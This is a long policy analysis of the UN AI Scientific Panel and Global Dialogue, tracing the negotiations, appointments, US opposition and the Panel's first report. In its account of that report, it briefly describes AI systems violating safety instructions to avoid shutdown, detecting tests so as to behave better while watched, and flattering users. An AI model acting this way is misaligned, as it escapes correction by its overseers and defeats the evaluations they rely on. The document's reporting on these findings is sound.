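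The advisory body proposed seven scheduled publications and meetings a year: an annual report and four thematic digests from the panel, and two meetings of the dialogue. The panel would also publish extra reports when new risks emerged. In 2025, the General Assembly made only one report and one Dialogue a year compulsory.

The loss is smaller if one counts only the dates related to risk. The quarterly digests were meant for areas where AI could help with the UN's development goals, so they would have given journalists few reasons to write about danger. The suggestion that one of the two yearly meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks was more important. Journalists would have found it much easier to write a story about risk from a meeting devoted to it than from a two-day Dialogue that also has to cover computing capacity, open-source software and cultural diversity.

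The advisory body also wanted governments to tell one another about serious AI incidents at the dialogue, especially those that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Reporting would have been voluntary, and governments might have withheld the worst cases. But the reports would have given a scheduled meeting some of the drama of the incidents themselves, which a discussion of best practices lacks. The final resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue but does not include incidents.

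*Governing AI for Humanity* named the public as the panel's third audience, after scientists and policymakers. It expressed concern that the flood of information about AI made it hard to tell hype from reality, which helped the big AI companies and hurt everyone else, and it hoped the panel could be an impartial source of good information. This is the closest any of the UN's main planning documents came to making the public a purpose of the panel, but informing the public isn't quite the same as getting its attention. People look for a reliable source only once they are interested, whereas an attention calendar has to reach people who have stopped thinking about the subject.

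The advisory body expected a yearly survey of risks to help set the agenda of the policy dialogue, which would give officials something like a regular schedule for paying attention to those risks. It compared the connection between the survey and the dialogue to that between the IPCC and the COP, but did not discuss why the COP gets press coverage.

While the advisory body was working, governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on digital cooperation. The April 2024 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, promised a panel that would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning". It also promised a yearly dialogue that would include experts from companies, universities and government AI safety institutes. Neither the reports nor the dialogue had an explicit public purpose.

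The General Assembly adopted the final Compact on 22 September 2024. The passage on the Panel, quoted in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, no longer mentions six-monthly reports or early warnings. Governments promised a panel "to promote scientific understanding" through assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, but did not specify whose understanding. The Compact committed governments to creating the Panel and the Dialogue but left open how often the Panel would report.

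### Seven months of drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a first draft on 19 March, and eight rounds of readings between April and the end of May. The draft went through three more revisions by mid-July.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which opened the drafting and summed up the consultations held by the end of February, gave unusual attention to readers outside government. Under the paper, the Panel would report at least once a year, publish each report before the Dialogue, and issue early warnings. Its reports would appear in all six official UN languages with "concise and accessible summaries". The resolution kept only the requirement for a yearly report. The Panel may still do the rest, but it can leave them out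 if it is short of money or time.

The yearly report appeared in the first draft and in every later one. The six-monthly reports proposed in the Compact's April 2024 draft were not restored, but the final text allows the Panel to issue thematic briefs as often as it likes, so it could still publish twice a year.

**Size and government influence.** The first draft gave the Panel two tiers. Twenty experts chosen by the Secretary-General would control the reports, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of forty. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small expert group because it could work quickly. The first revision, in May, replaced both tiers with a single panel of forty and created a "Plenary on AI", a new body of member states. According to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that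 followed the talks, the plenary would have met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work, helped choose the committee that appointed the Panel's members, and decided when and where each Dialogue took place.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments fought over this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the second revision, in June, removed the plenary. The Secretary-General would now recommend 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly would appoint them. Developing countries got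 part of what they wanted in the final text, which requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

How often the Panel would answer to governments changed with each compromise. It was twice a year under the plenary, then once under the second revision, which replaced the plenary with a discussion with the whole General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records an increase to "up to" two, which stayed in the resolution. These sessions could add dates to the calendar, but "up to" allows one or even none.

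The first draft set the opening Dialogue for New York in September 2025 and the next for Geneva in 2026. It also provided for heads of state and government to take part, and invited countries to offer to host later sessions. By June, the September session had shrunk to a side event during High-Level Week, and it later became an "informal meeting" to launch the Dialogue. The first full session moved to Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit. The reference to heads of state also disappeared, leaving a "high-level governmental segment" that ministers or ambassadors can fill.

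Climate coverage suggests that losing the heads of state and the outside hosts reduced the attention the Dialogue could attract, since leaders draw journalists to a COP and the host country's newspapers usually react most strongly. A Dialogue that moved between cities such as Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo could have reached a new national audience each time. Geneva and New York already have UN press corps and host more international meetings than most newspapers cover. However, the fixed venues make attendance cheaper for small delegations with permanent missions there, and they allow the Dialogue to meet even in years when no country offers to host it.

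The most contested question was whether the Dialogue should lead to an agreement. The third revision, in late June, called for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. In July, CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that a negotiated declaration had replaced it. The adopted text is weaker still. The ambassadors co-chairing the Dialogue in 2027 will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" to feed into the review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision.

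The weaker version has a reasonable argument in its favor. The ICC had wanted a Dialogue without binding outcomes so that participants could exchange experience without getting drawn into disputes over wording, and governments may well speak more frankly when nobody is drafting a text. But such disputes also account for much of the news coverage of a COP. Even if a General Assembly resolution on AI governance had been vague and toothless, journalists would have had something to follow.

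The Compact already applied only to civilian technology, and successive drafts of the resolution excluded military AI more firmly. The second revision only recalled the Compact's limit, and the third specified that the resolution itself did not deal with military AI. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* extended the restriction to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so the experts could not later take up the subject on their own. The General Assembly kept this wording.

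Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, including in long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the exclusion means the Panel cannot cover the AI risk that is perhaps easiest to photograph and explain. The line between civilian and military AI will also be hard to draw at times, since a company and an army can use the same model to look for software flaws. However, a panel with a say on weapons would have alarmed the countries that build them, and a resolution that covered weapons might never have passed by consensus.

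On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), writing with the Spanish co-facilitator, circulated the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Presumably at least one government objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August with the softer wording on common understandings. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, so there were no losing countries or vote tally to report that day. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) treats the consensus as an achievement at a time when governments agree on little.

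### The resolution as a timetable

The four-page UN General Assembly resolution contains few firm dates, and most of those are tied to other organisations' events.

| Item | What the resolution provides | Fixed, optional or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Summary report | One a year, presented at the Dialogue | Fixed |
| Publication date of the report | No date, and no minimum interval before the Dialogue | Undecided |
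| Thematic briefs | As many as the Panel thinks necessary | Optional |
| Updates to the General Assembly by the Panel Co-Chairs | Up to two a year | Optional in number, no dates |
| Launch meeting | High-Level Week, September 2025 | Fixed, once only |
| Dialogue | Every year, for up to two days | Fixed |
| City | Geneva and New York in turn | Fixed |
| Neighbouring event | AI for Good in 2026, the UN forum on science and technology in 2027 | Fixed for two sessions, undecided from 2028 |
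| Summary by the Dialogue Co-Chairs | One for each Dialogue, no deadline | Fixed, date undecided |
| Consultations on "common understandings" | Led by the 2027 Dialogue Co-Chairs before the 2027 review | Fixed, once only, date undecided |
| The cycle after the 2027 review | The General Assembly may decide on its continuation | Undecided |

If the Panel published its report at the Dialogue and gave no briefs or updates, journalists would have one occasion a year to write about it. The Panel could create five or six without any change to its mandate, for example by issuing two briefs, giving both General Assembly updates and publishing its report a few weeks before the Dialogue. It therefore has a good deal of control over the number of occasions, although the resolution asks the UN to support it from existing resources.

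A report released with the Dialogue may benefit from the reporters and ministers already there, as reports released around a COP seem to. But two separate events, say a report in March and a meeting in July, would remind people of the subject twice. The February proposal to publish in advance might have provided some of both advantages, since a report that has been out for a month can still be the main topic when governments meet.

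The Dialogue also has no fixed time of year, unlike the COP, which comes towards the end of the year. Its dates depend on the events it is held alongside. The first two sessions are ten months apart, in July 2026 and May 2027, and if the Dialogue returned to AI for Good in July 2028, the next gap would be fourteen months. This matters little to newsrooms, which work from lists of dates anyway, but more to the Panel, whose time for writing a "yearly" report would vary by several months. It also complicates measurement, because a rise in attention in May and one in July have to be compared with different seasonal baselines.

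The resolution has nothing about press work or outreach. The word "public" appears once, in a clause requiring voluntary contributions to be made public. Oweke, who was in the negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the thematic briefs are a way to inform the public of developments between annual reports. That is a reasonable reading, but that purpose is not in the resolution.

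### Compared with the IPCC

The most obvious difference is speed. The Panel is to report every year, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, though this comparison slightly overstates the Panel's advantage because each assessment comes out in instalments. Three working-group reports and a synthesis in six and a half years average one release about every twenty months. But the releases are bunched together, with gaps of years between assessments. The Panel will avoid such gaps if it keeps to its mandate of a yearly report.

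Each yearly report may look much like the last, though this is probably less of a problem for AI than it would be for climate change. A year brings new models, incidents and sometimes new kinds of evidence, so a report can describe what has changed since the previous summer. But the Panel only synthesises existing research, as the IPCC does, and journalists who cover AI will have seen much of the material already. Its reports will also carry less weight than an assessment that hundreds of scientists spent years writing. Still, experts appointed by the whole General Assembly can use the reports to give these journalists a judgement about which of the year's alarming stories deserve to be taken seriously.

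The Panel differs most from the IPCC in government approval. Governments approve every line of an IPCC summary, but they do not have to approve any of the Panel's report. This is one of the design's clearest advantages for drawing public attention, because the reports should be quicker and blunter, and a country with a large AI industry cannot insist on removing a sentence about catastrophic risk.

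The drawback is that governments can disown the report more easily than an IPCC summary they have agreed to, because they can treat it as the opinion of 40 individuals. Ho and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested line-by-line approval if legitimacy turned out to be the main concern. For drawing regular attention to AI risk, a readable report every year seems better than an agreed one every seven, though that may not be true for policy.

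The Panel and the IPCC must both be policy-relevant without being prescriptive, so this rule doesn't put the Panel at a disadvantage. It does make the Panel's reports less newsworthy, because "experts call for a ban" is a simpler story than "experts find evidence of growing risk". But the rule applies to the report, and members serve in a personal capacity. Nothing in the resolution prevents a Panel Co-Chair from giving an opinion in an interview on the day of publication, as long as it is clear that the Panel has not adopted it. If Co-Chairs did this too often, it would be hard to believe that their opinions were separate from the Panel's.

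The absence of a plenary is mostly an advantage. The "Plenary on AI" in the May draft would have added two meetings a year to the calendar, but it would also have chosen the date and place of every Dialogue. Governments could then have stalled over those decisions, as they have in the IPCC's timetable dispute, and left all the other dates in doubt.

Dropping the plenary left the Panel without a body that could settle its rules. Oweke points out that the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary to decide how experts prepare reports, reach decisions and handle conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on such principles for AI, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the process for writing the rules undefined. An early dispute over procedure could delay a report or damage its reputation, and the Panel has no assembly of members to settle the dispute.

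The lack of a treaty is a more serious handicap than any of these. IPCC reports inform negotiations over commitments and money, which gives newspapers a reason to explain the science again before each major decision. Without a treaty to negotiate, a government at the Dialogue that disagrees with a finding on dangerous capabilities can ignore it.

A treaty would not guarantee attention, as the biodiversity convention shows, and waiting for one could have delayed the Panel by a decade. The design adopted in 2025 is well suited to producing a report every year, but it gives countries little to argue about when the report appears. The timetable requires governments to agree on something only once, in the planned consultations on common understandings.

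## Launch, appointments and American opposition, September 2025 to June 2026

In the ten months between the General Assembly's resolution and the first report, the UN launched the Dialogue, chose the Panel's members and held a vote on them. Few newspapers would normally be interested in these steps. American opposition made the launch and the vote more newsworthy, but much of the resulting coverage was about who should govern AI.

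### The launch and the American objection

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, at an informal meeting during High-Level Week. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres promised every country "a seat at the table of AI" and opened the call for Panel candidates. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government stayed away but two American companies came. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about helping poorer countries catch up, while Meta encouraged other governments to follow the White House's AI Action Plan.

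The United States had stated its position the day before, at a Security Council debate on AI. The Council can discuss military AI, which is outside the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability is small (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said later in the meeting, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

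Kratsios argued that broad regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He said a good future with AI depends on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not "bureaucratic management". He described "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that obstruct responsible use of the technology. As an alternative to global governance, he proposed that the United States export complete packages of AI technology to its partners. CSIS attributes the American position partly to concern about China, a motive Kratsios did not spell out. The AI Action Plan, published that July, claimed that China had growing influence over international governance bodies.

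This was a sharp change in American policy. The first Trump administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found an international partnership on AI. Only a month earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed both new bodies in the same debate and criticised "unilateralism and protectionism". Panama and Guyana welcomed them too, and Pakistan's defence minister said that AI governance had to rest on the legitimacy of the UN. These replies mostly concerned which countries get a say and hardly addressed Kratsios's claim that regulation does harm. A more direct answer would have been that neither body can regulate anything, since the Panel writes reports and the Dialogue negotiates no text. An American official could respond that international bodies tend to grow, and that one draft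 of the resolution had called for a negotiated declaration.

### Choosing forty experts

The call for candidates closed on 31 October. The post is unpaid, but the UN's *FAQ* counts more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, and in early February 2026 Guterres published a list of 19 women and 21 men. The UN's *Panel Members* shows 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Most members work at universities.

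On 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the membership. America's European and Asian allies voted for the list, as did Russia and China.

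The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Newsday, she also said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had picked the members. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, a Russian member who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

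Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote, as did Mexico. Spain quoted its prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." Britain's delegate said that people would use the Panel's reports only if they trusted the Panel, and urged its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

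The complaint about transparency had some merit, since UN offices screened the candidates and the Assembly voted on a finished list. But the countries that had pressed hardest for a say were satisfied with the outcome. In its statement that day, the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list and recalled that it had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection.

The Panel first met online on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told the members that they were "in a race against time", with a few months to settle their methods and deliver an assessment. The election was probably the most useful thing the Panel did that spring to attract public attention. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn had opened its story about the list, *UN unveils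 independent panel on AI*, with Ressa and Bengio a month before they had any special role. Ressa also knows from experience how newsrooms work. However, Bengio is well known for warning about catastrophic risk, so governments that think the subject gets too much attention may suspect the Panel of favouring his views. At a General Assembly briefing in June, India asked that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the Panel's work.

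### Who might influence the Panel

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, argued in his June article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel needed protection from governments, technology companies and the UN itself.

All members serve in a personal capacity, but some also hold government appointments. Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Bengio said at the June briefing that no member could veto the majority's view, but a member who rejected a conclusion could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report (transcript in United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Nobody used this option for the first report.

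Oweke was concerned that UN agencies compete for shrinking donor funds and sometimes lobby governments to enlarge their own mandates at other agencies' expense. According to Oweke, governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the digital office to run the secretariat alone. In practice, the digital office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. These three bodies had also reviewed the candidates. The UN says the secretariat's role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is broader than the help Oweke says governments wanted. However, the Panel has to ask for such support, and the UN may not review or approve its findings.

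Company influence has caused the most argument. Four members have their main posts at large US technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. None of the four is American, and the Panel's two American members are academics. Concerns about companies and governments can overlap in the same member. France's AI envoy described Barral as France's nominee, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

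Four of the forty members cannot outvote the rest, but they could influence a chapter that few others know enough to challenge. Oweke points out that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The figure of four understates the Panel's commercial ties, because other members have founded companies and industry pays for much of AI research. But a Panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build and test their systems.

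At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest in practice when "many members" had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Ressa said that members disclose their interests repeatedly, that confidentiality rules apply, and that few people outside the Panel can see its documents or attend its meetings. She distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she called healthy, from interference. These safeguards are sensible, but they mostly work inside the Panel. Ressa said that members were very transparent with one another about undue influence, but that doesn't help outsiders who want to check.

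The dispute continued after the report came out. Tech Policy Press noted that the report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Stories like these put the Panel in the news but contain little about AI risk, and they give readers a reason to discount its next warning.

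### What reporters made of the procedure

Axios (2025) treated the September launch as a story about the United States, which might stay out of any future agreement on AI disasters. High-Level Week brings reporters to the UN but also gives them many other things to cover, so even the American objection had to compete for coverage. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, observed that President Trump's speech the day before Kratsios's, together with a broken elevator and teleprompter, had received a great deal of media attention.

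The February vote received wider coverage because a news agency reported it. Newspapers on Long Island and in Minnesota ran the story, and the headline of the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) ended with the words "over US objections". At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed two people, one of them American, to a UN oversight body without a vote. If the United States had not objected, the Panel's appointment would probably also have gone through without a vote and been less newsworthy.

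Euronews (2026) did connect the vote with risk, in an article that also described researchers leaving AI companies. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, formerly of Anthropic, had warned that "the world is in peril". A scheduled UN event thus gave journalists an occasion to write about danger, as an attention calendar is supposed to, though the warning came from a former company employee. The St. Louis American, by contrast, reported the appointment of Alvitta Ottley as good news about a local professor. A handful of articles can show what interested reporters about the vote, but not whether coverage of AI risk rose above its baseline.

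Measuring such a rise would be hard in any case, because two other major AI events fell in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, published its second edition that month. Bengio had told the Security Council that more than 100 independent experts worked on it, with a mandate from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of government summits that began in Britain in 2023, took place in New Delhi later that month. Reporters therefore had both to cover five months before the UN's own report and meeting.

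The summit was far bigger than anything at the UN. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a figure of 600,000 recorded participants, against just over 1,000 at the previous summit in Paris. The paper also describes a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. The image people remembered was of the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands. The summit's crowds and celebrities did not necessarily lead to stories about risk.

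Guterres spoke about the new Panel in New Delhi on 20 February and asked for "Less hype, less fear". The request was reasonable for a scientific body but not very newsworthy. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), published the same day, led with Kratsios.

### What American opposition does to visibility

The United States was among the 86 countries, along with China, that endorsed the New Delhi declaration on AI. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, which reports the endorsement, concludes that Washington accepts voluntary coordination and rejects binding rules. This preference can't fully explain the vote against the Panel, which has no power to bind anyone. Perhaps the United States objects to a permanent body inside the UN, where it has one of 193 votes and can be outvoted.

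The American rejection limits public attention mainly by keeping American leaders and commitments out of the Dialogue. CSIS thought it had substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because governing a technology is difficult without the country that leads in it. The media may lose interest too, as American television networks did when the COP climate conference in Belém went ahead without the United States. Companies such as Microsoft can fill some of the gap because they are famous and build AI systems, but they can't commit a government to anything.

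The opposition also supplied conflict, which the Dialogue otherwise lacks, but the conflict was weak. A bloc that threatens to walk out of a climate conference can sink the decision, which creates some suspense. The United States, by contrast, lost by 117 votes to 2 and had no text to block afterwards. Its objection will also lose novelty each time an official repeats it. In New Delhi, Kratsios introduced it with the words "As the Trump Administration has now said many times".

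The clearest disagreement about risk in these ten months was at the Security Council, where Bengio said that humanity might lose control of AI and Kratsios dismissed existential risk within the same three hours. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue had arranged it. An American delegation would probably draw more coverage to AI risk by coming to the Dialogue and disputing the Panel's findings than by staying at home.

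## The first report and the first Dialogue, July 2026

The Panel released its preliminary report on Wednesday 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting and five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. News agencies reported its warnings about AI risk. At the Dialogue, governments talked more about access to AI than about its dangers.

### Six weeks of writing

The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) has 46 pages before the references. Panel Co-Chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that disliked the report, puts the drafting at three months, which may include the weeks the Panel spent settling its methods. Either way, the Panel worked quickly, and the haste shows in places. For example, according to the executive summary, over 60 per cent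 of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent since 1940, and only for the United States.

António Guterres launched the report at UN headquarters in New York. According to an automatic UN transcript, he first announced a change to the UN's budget rules, then spoke briefly about AI and left the questions to the Panel Co-Chairs. Both joined remotely, Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Ressa from Amsterdam's airport. The official text of Guterres's remarks includes the line "We can no longer say we did not know," which Ressa repeated (United Nations, 2026).

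In the press release, the United Nations (2026) offered interviews with Panel members and said more than 30 of them would be in Geneva. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. The five-day gap between the report and the Dialogue gave journalists two occasions to write about AI. It also left delegations only two full working days to read the report, so few speeches can have drawn on it much.

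### Capabilities, computing power and control

Ressa made three main points to reporters: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. The simplest evidence for the first point is a set of benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, sixteen months later |
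| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% |

The Panel has two measures that support Ressa's statement that progress is speeding up. Rising scores alone show only that there is progress. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from about 40 benchmarks, the best models gained 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can finish by how long they would take a human expert. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. This raises its yearly growth from about 3.5-fold to about sixfold.

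The Panel reports that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of these models. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

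The Panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act on their own, will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them, and could behave better during the test than they would afterwards. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. Outsiders can check little of this, because AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that governments see.

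The most concrete passage is a box on Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. One model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. With help from such models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a normal month of 2025. The same ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, and the Panel does not predict which side will gain more.

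### How much of the report concerns risk

Most of the report deals with problems, but only a small part deals with losing control of AI. Of the eight headings in the chapter on evidence, two are mainly about the difficulty of testing and controlling AI, two are about damage to public information and human rights, and four are about who builds AI, who can use it, and what people need to benefit. Loss of control is one of nine points under the heading on AI agents. In the chapter on the Panel's seven subject areas, loss of control shares a section with energy use, electronic waste and critical minerals.

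The Panel intended this balance, and its mandate requires it to cover opportunities. It reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, in places where patients could then get treatment. Some of the evidence shows both benefit and harm. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a tutoring version that gave only hints improved it by 127 per cent. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had worked without AI.

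The report devotes only a few lines to biological weapons. The Panel lists their development by non-state groups among the subjects it can't yet draw confident conclusions about, and it considers military uses outside its mandate.

The report also has plenty of material on harm that has already happened, so coverage of AI risk need not be about loss of control. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In 11 countries of the global South, people have used AI to make sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children. A local newspaper could explain either fact more easily than why a model might behave differently during a test.

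### A definition without developers

Some of the sharpest criticism of the report concerned how it describes such harms. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the problem starts with the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people have designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both references to human choices in 2023. The European Union's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The Panel's definition mentions neither human-defined objectives nor design, and describes AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act".

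Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere". The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, but companies released them after training them on human ratings that rewarded flattery. On this view, warnings about AI's terrifying power even serve as free advertising for the companies, because the warnings draw attention to the machine and away from the people who build and sell it.

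The complaint about wording is fair, but Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the responsible people are effectively absent from the report. The Panel also writes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It is also not enough to answer that models lie only because developers prompted them in ways that allowed it. A company can be responsible for behaviour it did not want or foresee, as a carmaker can be for faulty brakes.

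The wording still matters for news coverage because a reporter can call a company for comment if it is described as having released a harmful product, but has nobody to call if the harm is described only as something chatbots started doing. Salvaggio suggests following the IPCC, which reminds readers year after year that human activity causes global warming.

### The missing recommendations

Ten reporters asked questions at the launch, and about half of them wanted to know what governments should do. The Italian news agency ANSA asked which concrete commitment the Panel Co-Chairs would push for in Geneva. Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Its reporter pointed out that the US government had taken away two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and reinstated them only the night before. South Africa's public broadcaster asked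 whether the process was backwards, with policy arriving too late.

The Panel Co-Chairs declined to recommend anything, although Ressa admitted that this "may sound like a cop-out". Bengio replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah," when the Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need a broader joint initiative.

AFP's reporter made the best case against this restraint, arguing that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science and "it didn't work", so many of its experts eventually joined the campaign and told governments what to do. If findings alone did not get governments to act on climate change, it is hard to see why they would on AI. Journalists also find it harder to follow up findings than recommendations. A year after a recommendation, they can ask who complied, but the alarming finding that nobody can guarantee control of AI has no obvious second story. Manushya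 Foundation criticized the report more harshly, calling it a "citation collage" and comparing its "hands-off approach" to that of Pontius Pilate.

Bengio answered that if the Panel made recommendations, "our work would become very politicized", which would damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as has happened to some extent in the wrangling over IPCC summaries. Ressa added that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. The American objections of the previous autumn give this argument some force. A report that called for an international testing body would have confirmed the White House's suspicion that the UN wants centralised control of AI.

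The Dialogue negotiates no text, so, like the Panel, it can't prescribe anything. Yet Ressa told reporters that the "prescribing happens next week in Geneva", and Bengio said that the Dialogue had a mandate to find convergence on policy.

The Panel's report does not strictly follow the rule. It says that AI agents are "a step change that demands action", and that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, which comes close to recommending the Panel's own parent organisation. Guterres, whom the rule does not bind, told governments not to wait.

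AFP's reporter also hinted at a compromise, in which the Panel would state what is likely to happen if governments take a particular course. The IPCC does something similar when it estimates how far emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given limit. This leaves the decision to governments while giving newspapers a number to report. Bengio stressed that AI progress could stall next month or continue exponentially, so the evidence may be too thin for such estimates. But he also said that societies lack both the policies and the international coordination to cope with exponential progress. The Panel's next report could set out which policies and coordination would be missing in each case, without recommending them.

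Five of the reporters' ten questions concerned the concentration of power or the position of countries that don't build AI. Nobody asked specifically about loss of control. Bengio raised the possibility that AI systems could design better versions of themselves only in reply to a question about urgency, and said some people in the industry thought this might be 18 months to two years away.

### "The floor of our concern"

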